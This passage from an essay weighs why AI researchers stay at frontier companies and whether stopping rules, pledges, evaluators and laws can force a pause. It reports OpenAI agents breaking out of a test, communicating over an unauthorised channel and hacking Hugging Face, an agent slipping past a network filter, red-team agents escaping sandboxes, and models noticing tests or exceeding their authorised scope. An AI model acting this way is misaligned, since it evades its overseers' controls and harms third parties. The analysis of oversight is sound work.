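Coxon's thread got more than 100 million views, compared with about one million for Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February, which came with the warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a belief can spread through repetition alone, whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right. The replies from Hubinger and Marks are better evidence that he described his colleagues' beliefs correctly. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in late August, also called the account "broadly accurate". But people who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to post, and nobody polled the staff.

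Some critics called the posts marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, asked why the companies didn't just stop. He argued that the danger comes from one kind of system, agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few limits on what they may do. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI could give these up and lose almost no revenue.

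If Newport is right, a company could avoid the danger and keep its lead by giving up reckless hacking agents, and the usual excuses for racing would no longer be valid. But he was guessing what Hubinger meant. Hubinger was talking about superintelligence, and Newport doubts that these agents can become superintelligent. Giving them up would be sensible, but it wouldn't address Hubinger's worry.

In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering ever. Nearly all of its 5,300 employees became millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. Coxon spent the first day of trading with protesters outside the company's headquarters. Ten days earlier, he had called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but said he was keeping them because he liked money. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that after people mocked him, he promised to give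 everything the shares earned to AI safety organisations.

Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit at about the same time as Coxon, then published an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He wrote that he had left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

### Reasons for staying

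Three years earlier, many readers were baffled when AI researchers signed a public statement about the risk of extinction and then went back to work. Daniel Eth (2023) listed seven possible reasons for staying in *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?*, without endorsing or attacking them.

Three of the reasons concern the effects of AGI: its benefits might outweigh even a risk of extinction, it might reduce other catastrophic risks, or it might be worth having even if it did cause human extinction. Sean Goedecke added in September 2026 that any AI able to end humanity could also save it. Someone could accept all these reasons for building AGI and still think that the present companies are building it too fast.

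The other four reasons concern the researcher's own part. The table adds a fifth, which safety researchers often give.

| Reason for staying | What would have to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| My own research isn't risky | It doesn't help to make the most capable models | The company uses it to train or sell them |
| AGI is still far off | There will be time to leave later | AI already does much of the research on its successors |
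| Science is worth doing for its own sake | Knowing how to build AGI is separate from building it | Each discovery goes straight into the next model |
| AGI is inevitable and will go better if I'm involved | Nobody can stop it, and I can change how it turns out | Rivals agree to slow down, or nobody acts on my advice |
| My safety research needs the newest models | Outsiders can't get the same access | Outside evaluators do similar work |

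Coxon himself once relied on the belief that there was still time. At OpenAI he worried about superintelligence but felt he was in "the warm-up to actual crunchtime", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He assumed governments would slow AI development if necessary. A friend urged him to stop working on pretraining because it might endanger the world, but he continued. AI then improved at mathematics much faster than he expected, and by 2026 he saw it as an everyday part of the job that models could detect when they were being tested.

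This reason has the advantage that it can expire, as it did for Coxon. But it is easy to extend, because a researcher can truthfully say "not yet" at every stage before the last one. A researcher who relies on it should write down what she expects AI to be unable to do in two years, so that she can't postpone the date without admitting it.

### "It will happen anyway"

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risks of AI. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more and thought Anthropic might play an important part in the disaster. He thought no company had an adequate plan, and that the medical and economic benefits didn't currently justify the risk of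 building superintelligence. He suspected that even a selfish person would do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learned more about safety.

Carlsmith therefore accepts most of the argument for stopping. He thinks the only good reason to try to build superintelligence is that somebody else might build it otherwise, and he admits that people also use this as an excuse to be "part of the action". In his view, a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't let any company try to build superintelligence given what is known today.

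"AGI is inevitable" is a much stronger claim than "my resignation wouldn't stop it", but people often use the second as if it proved the first. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Anyone who signed presumably believes that people can change how fast AI develops. They can still say that one resignation wouldn't change it, but then they need a reason to think they can do more from inside.

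In his full thread, which appears in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon argues that anyone who accepts the race should have to be extraordinarily sure there is no better path. He was fairly hopeful about agreements between American companies, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made them easier to reach. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought that doing so might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

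Carlsmith considered the argument that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if everyone stopped, and that each company should therefore do what it wants them all to do. He decided that this didn't require Anthropic to shut down, because some rivals seem determined to continue whatever others do. That is a claim about particular companies and governments, and their actions could disprove it. A researcher who stays for this reason should be able to name those rivals, and should reconsider if they offer to stop.

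*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a more cynical version, in which people assume that someone else will build superintelligence and that they may as well get rich before they die. It suggests that this may be partly true but often misses how people really think. The cynic is honest with himself about the danger, but his belief that he can't affect it also lets him keep his salary.

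### Influence from inside

People who stay for influence usually have specific goals. Carlsmith's examples include showing the public how models misbehave, setting good standards for the industry, and supporting regulation or a pause at the right time. He thought the AI industry looked worse when he imagined it without Anthropic, but noted that a fair comparison would also have to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

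Suppose that Anthropic's existence lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives on average, or about 15,000 for each of its 5,300 employees. If Anthropic raises the risk by one point instead, each employee's average share is about 15,000 deaths. An employee can't easily tell which is true, because the answer depends on what would have happened without the company.

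Carlsmith didn't think Anthropic's overall effect had to determine whether a particular person should work there. An employee normally strengthens whatever her company does, so working for a harmful company is usually harmful. But someone in an unusual job could do good there. For example, Hubinger's work at Anthropic seemed worthwhile to Carlsmith whether or not the company was harmful overall.

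She can check whether she has any influence by asking whether what she and her colleagues found ever changes the outcome when safety conflicts with something the company wants. Easy victories are weak evidence of influence. Carlsmith was wary of any hope that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business, and Zarkesh's experience suggests he was right to be. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would make a decision that risked its falling behind. He describes a company that at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable.

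Sharma described the general difficulty more gently in his resignation letter, which Global News quotes. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

To have influence, employees also have to speak up. Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to do so before he started at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval only to write about his own work there, and can otherwise publish what he likes about AI if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself. Hubinger and Marks were still employees when they posted, so staying doesn't have to mean keeping quiet. In the discussion of *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post urging people to quit, some readers suggested a union that could strike for a pause. One worried that a union might care more about salaries than about extinction.

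### Safety research that needs the newest models

An alignment researcher can say that the problems she studies appear first in the most capable models, which only the companies have. This is often true, but it would be a weaker reason to stay if outsiders had better access. Benton left Anthropic for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and Anthropic has since brought in outside evaluators. If outside evaluators can run the same experiments, the researcher no longer needs to be an employee to run hers.

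Her research also has to address the right problem soon enough. Carlsmith's new job was to help write the description of how Claude should behave. He raised the objection that most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey such a description, and a better one wouldn't help with that. He gave the objection some weight but took the job anyway, partly to learn how alignment works in practice. Marks thought researchers had only methods that "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. If he is right, there is plenty of useful work to do, but the people doing it need more time, and the work of the rest of their company leaves them less of it.

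People can also call almost any job at an AI company "safety work". *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticises 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, for recommending jobs at AGI companies that have little to do with safety, such as product engineering and IT support. The organisation removed one of the jobs after the author complained. A researcher could check her own job by counting the hours she spends each week on work that the company would pay for even if it didn't care about safety.

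### Pay and colleagues

In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one reader asked how he could be comfortable taking shares in Anthropic, since his job might lead him to conclude that the company should stop training or releasing a model, which would cost him money. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. But he also wanted the money for donations, his family and his own freedom, so he planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider later.

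An Anthropic employee replied that he had often argued for measures that would cost the company money, and couldn't remember thinking about his shares when he did. Another reader said this proved little, because people don't notice everything that affects their decisions. The research on motivated reasoning supports that objection, since the students in the lawsuit experiment didn't feel biased either.

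Giving the shares away doesn't remove the conflict. According to another employee in the same discussion, Anthropic added three dollars for every dollar of shares that relatively early staff gave to charity, for up to half of their shares. Someone who pledged $1 million of shares could therefore send $4 million to charity, but only $2 million if the share price halved. A generous employee might find it harder than a selfish one to support a decision that would ruin the company, because she would feel she was taking money from the people she wanted to help.

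Marks says that senior employees are the most worried about the danger from AI. Senior people usually own more shares, so if money made people deny the danger, they should be the least worried. If his impression is correct, money may be affecting a different belief. A person can say that AI might kill everyone and comfortably keep her job, as long as she also believes that leaving would make no difference or that her company is much safer than its rivals.

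Zarkesh thinks this second belief was the mistaken one. Yang (2026) summarises his example in *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*. OpenAI voluntarily published data about how well its models were learning during pretraining, and people at Anthropic were inclined to see this as a competitive trick. If they had seen it as a sincere attempt to cooperate, they would have had to ask whether Anthropic's own racing was still doing any good. So they had a motive to underestimate *r*, humanity's chance of surviving a rival's AGI, in the inequality for joining a race.

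He said he hadn't realised how much this shaped his judgement until he left, because a bias is hard to see when the clever, kind people around you share it. While he still worked there, he called the culture a "hive mind", according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员*. After hundreds of conversations with outsiders, he decided he had been too prejudiced against Altman. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI", and of China, that helped to justify pushing ahead.

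Two former employees are a small sample, and leaving creates biases of its own. Zarkesh spent three months talking to people outside Anthropic, and his views moved towards theirs, just as he says they had moved towards his colleagues' views when he worked there. He also has a motive to believe that he was right to leave. Still, his experience suggests an easy test for an employee who thinks that only her company can be trusted. She could spend time with her counterparts at a rival and ask what they would do in the situations that worry her.

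### Three different jobs

The argument for stopping applies most directly to pretraining researchers, who can hardly deny that their work brings AGI nearer. One of Coxon's former colleagues at OpenAI said that he was "building the brain" and that other people then taught it how to behave.

People often tell worried researchers to stay because their replacements would care less about the danger. This is a weak reason to stay in pretraining, because a researcher's worries have little effect on the model. A worried researcher and an unworried one would produce the same model if they were equally good at making it learn faster. A worried pretraining researcher has a better excuse if she says that she is easy to replace, or that her company ought to reach AGI first.

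A researcher could also change jobs within the company. Coxon arranged to move from pretraining to safety research a week before he resigned, but found that it didn't help because he still belonged to a company that he thought shouldn't be in the AI race.

Caring about the danger is part of being good at alignment research. A worried researcher may look for failures that a less worried one would miss, so the world could lose something if she left. Hubinger's statement that there is no plan yet is a reason for people like him to keep working on one. But the third premise still applies, because some safety work also helps to sell the model, and a respected safety team makes a company look more trustworthy. A worried researcher should consider leaving if her company keeps publicising her research but doesn't act on it when acting would be expensive.

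She also has more reason than Coxon's old colleagues in pretraining to ask for a slowdown, since it would give her the time she says she needs, and she can ask for one without resigning.

A chief executive can't say that his choices make no difference, because he can slow his company down, and rivals who were hurrying to catch up may then feel less pressure. His only defense is to claim that his company is safer than the others and has to stay ahead, and he has more to gain from believing this than anyone else.

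In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an exchange between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company a lot, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were expensive. But if the comment Calvin quoted reflects what Anthropic believes, the company will make sacrifices for safety only while it expects to stay in first place.

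In an essay announcing a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, Amodei wrote that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Taken literally, this is a promise to stop if he becomes convinced of something like strict impossibility, which nobody has proved and which his own worried staff don't claim. Hubinger fears that Anthropic won't find a way to align superintelligence before it builds one, and that could happen while Amodei still believed safe AI was possible.

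## Can rules set in advance keep self-interest from deciding when to stop?

Amodei promises to stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but the promise takes effect only if he changes his mind about whether safe AI is possible. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei explains neither why he thinks safe AI is possible nor why he would notice if he were wrong. Someone who is fooling himself about the danger won't change his mind, so the promise fails when it is most needed.

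A developer can guard against self-interest by saying in advance which finding would make it stop and who will decide whether that has happened. Naming the finding tests the developer's good faith. It can also restrain the developer, because the decision is made before an expensive model is waiting for release, much as someone might give a friend their car keys at the start of a party.

### What a stopping rule needs

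A good rule has a trigger, a way of measuring it, a judge, a consequence and a penalty for breaking the rule. Suppose a company promises to stop training any model that tries to copy itself to an outside computer in at least one test run in 1,000. It may resume only when an outside panel agrees that the company has fixed the problem. If it keeps training anyway, it has to give $5 billion to charity.

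| Part | In this example | How the company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model tries to copy itself at least once per 1,000 runs | Decide afterwards that some attempts don't count |
| Measurement | Test runs | Run too few of them |
| Judge | An outside panel | Choose sympathetic members |
| Consequence | Training stops until the panel agrees | Continue the work on a model with another name |
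| Cost of breach | $5 billion | Rewrite the rule before breaking it |

A company can easily underestimate a risk by testing too little. If a model tries to copy itself once per 1,000 runs on average, a company that does 300 runs has a 74% chance of seeing no attempt. It would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Like the people in the payment experiments who didn't click the button, a company that would rather not know can save money on testing and still truthfully say that it never found the problem.

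The penalty for breaking the rule has to be larger than the gain. If stopping would lose the company $8 billion in sales and the penalty is $5 billion, the company would be $3 billion better off carrying on and paying. The rule also needs all five of its parts to work. If each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole rule works only 59% of the time.

The trigger also has to come early enough. Stopping after the first catastrophe would not help if, as Yudkowsky thinks, the first serious failure would kill everyone.

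### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required, as the research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes similar conditions for halting in other developers' policies.

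The pledge therefore had a trigger and a consequence, but its choice of judge was weaker because the decision stayed inside the company, as was normal in the industry. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), Anthropic's plan sent high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group that reported to the company's leadership and a board committee, and Google DeepMind had its own councils.

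The consequences for breaking the pledge were the weakest part, because Anthropic could change the policy. On 24 February 2026 it issued version 3.0 and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the pledge with a roadmap of safety goals, risk reports and outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

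Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. But he admitted that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. That worked because he couldn't untie himself, but Anthropic could change its own policy.

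The condition about a lead greatly weakens the trigger. Suppose three companies are two months apart and all adopt the same rule, which counts only a lead of at least six months as significant. None would have to pause, however dangerous their models became. The rule would restrain a company only when it was so far ahead that it would lose little by pausing.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. A suspicious reader would say that Anthropic kept its promise only until doing so might require a sacrifice. Legg had already argued in 2008 that a lone pause may achieve little, and Anthropic could have used that argument in 2023 as a reason not to make the pledge.

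A more generous explanation is that Anthropic had hoped for binding promises from all its rivals and, when it didn't get them, had an honest reason to reconsider its own. In 2023 it could reasonably hope that its policy would spread, and to some extent it did. GovAI notes that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic's later actions help distinguish the two explanations. If the company dropped the pledge only because lone pauses achieve little, it should want joint ones. It could have promised, for instance, to stop whenever its main rivals did, with an outside body checking everyone. Version 3.0 includes recommendations for the whole industry, and in September Amodei called for companies and governments to coordinate. But in November he wrote that pausing AI development was undesirable as well as infeasible. Mowshowitz wants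 him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If Amodei would oppose even that, the weakness of lone pauses can't be his only reason.

The removal is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, since an honest company could have made the same decision as a self-serving one. It is much stronger evidence that the company could withdraw its pledge when the pledge became inconvenient.

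Putting such promises into law doesn't entirely solve the problem. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another "for real".

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) lists four other services as victims. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack. Over the next five months, OpenAI paused training twice and held back one model.

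| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that the coming Astra model might be "Critical" for cybersecurity | Reward-based training of models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Some training had resumed by 18 August, and the largest run began on 28 August |
| September pause | On 20 September an agent got past a network filter and used an outside chatbot | Training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | Work resumed on 1 October, but not the run with the escape |
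| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | The release planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

OpenAI's August pause had something like a rule behind it. The company's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, the highest of which is "Critical". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying it wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with its largest run. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching the thresholds, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

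A company may revise its rules when it knows most about what they should say, which is also when it has the strongest motive to loosen them. To judge the revision, an outsider would need to see both versions and the reason for each change. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, the top of its scale. OpenAI responded by tightening controls on the model, but still began releasing it two days later, with limits on its hacking abilities.

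The measurement worked well in September. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes of the escape, and staff received it three minutes later, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's admission that the agents found ways to "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI said it fixed these weaknesses before resuming training.

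OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when its repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

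The pauses were expensive, which may count against the charge that self-interest decides when to stop. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that the new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, at a time when OpenAI's investors were already disappointed with its growth. Liu also reports that some people thought the August pause was marketing, or a respectable excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and nobody outside the company could easily tell whether they were right.

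The pauses may have been sincere, but a selfish company would also have stopped, because agents that break into other companies' computers bring lawsuits and angry politicians. Suppose 30% of companies decide these matters by self-interest, and that 70% of these companies would pause after such an incident, compared with 95% of the others. Learning that a company paused would then lower the probability that it decides by self-interest from 30% to only 24%.

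OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company gave up a planned release over test results, not after another attack. The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI said it needed more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks after news of the decision. The rule worked if the newer model passed the tests that its predecessor had failed, but not if OpenAI relaxed them.

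No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Amodei moved the start of pretraining for the next model from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, and said he would wait longer if he wasn't satisfied by then. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

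No pledge required the delay, which makes it a real, if small, sacrifice. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Amodei also announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors had already paid their $81 billion.

### Who else could force a stop?

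The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, couldn't oblige anyone to slow down, not even the people who signed it.

In September, Amodei (2026) took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

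His first step was for each company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who would check whether it kept its safety commitments. Banks already have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting embedded evaluators, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

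Six people from METR started in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and that METR can object to these in public. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what evaluators could publish, and both still choose their evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and noted that large banks get whole teams of examiners.

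The first results came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That may be a good reason, but it means readers have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, although METR can't stop a training run.

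The six companies that signed the White House accord promised an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But the accord has no penalties, so nobody can use it to force a stop. Illinois's SB 315 makes auditing a legal duty, so a company can't call off an audit when the questions become awkward. Auditors only report what they find, though, so a stop would still require an official or a court with the power to order one.

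Most of these arrangements let work continue unless somebody finds a danger. A safety case instead puts the burden on the developer to give an organised argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have a history of using safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers developing AI systems as well as releasing them, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk is acceptable. The no-guarantee claim therefore doesn't rule out a safety case, but strict impossibility, if true, would mean that no honest developer could ever make one for an AGI.

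If Anthropic had to make a safety case before training a superintelligence, Hubinger's remark that the company has no plan yet for aligning one would be enough to block the training. But motivated reasoners are good at building a case for what they already want to do, so a safety case needs a reviewer who is trying to find the mistakes and has the power to reject it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something similar in November. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that he wants developers to agree on a shared limit on their models' capabilities, and on what they must demonstrate before anyone exceeds it. They might, for example, have to demonstrate a new way to monitor models that doesn't depend on reading their reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

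Pachocki suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the prediction error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and he thought unknown new abilities might appear at around 0.70. But companies train on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Later training can also make a model more capable without changing its score. A developer could therefore stay within a limit based on this score while its models kept improving, so Pachocki would combine several measures.

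Of the two companies' proposals described here, only the one in Amodei's November essay would give the decision to somebody else. He asked for a law that would let authorities block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model. It would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait.

Anthropic is trying out a wait of its own, but only for 14 days. Amodei recommends a wait at least four times as long as his company's. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. If Amodei is right about the danger, the gap roughly measures how much competition is reducing caution.

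Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) think even the law Anthropic's CEO wants would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, so no one would judge when a model was safe enough.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who could force a stop |
|---|---|---|
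| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | A request to the US government | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | METR is working at Anthropic | Only the company; METR can publish its concerns |
| White House accord | Six companies have signed | Only the companies |
| Pachocki's ceiling | A proposal | Only the companies, unless it became law |
| Amodei's five principles | A proposal | A government authority |
| Casar and Sanders's ban | A bill | The government |

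A government authority would have its own interests, such as staying ahead of China, and would get most of its evidence from the companies it was judging. Amodei's proposal tries to solve the second problem by also requiring embedded evaluators, who could see what was happening inside a company so that the authority could act on it. Anthropic has so far let in the evaluators, but the authority doesn't exist.
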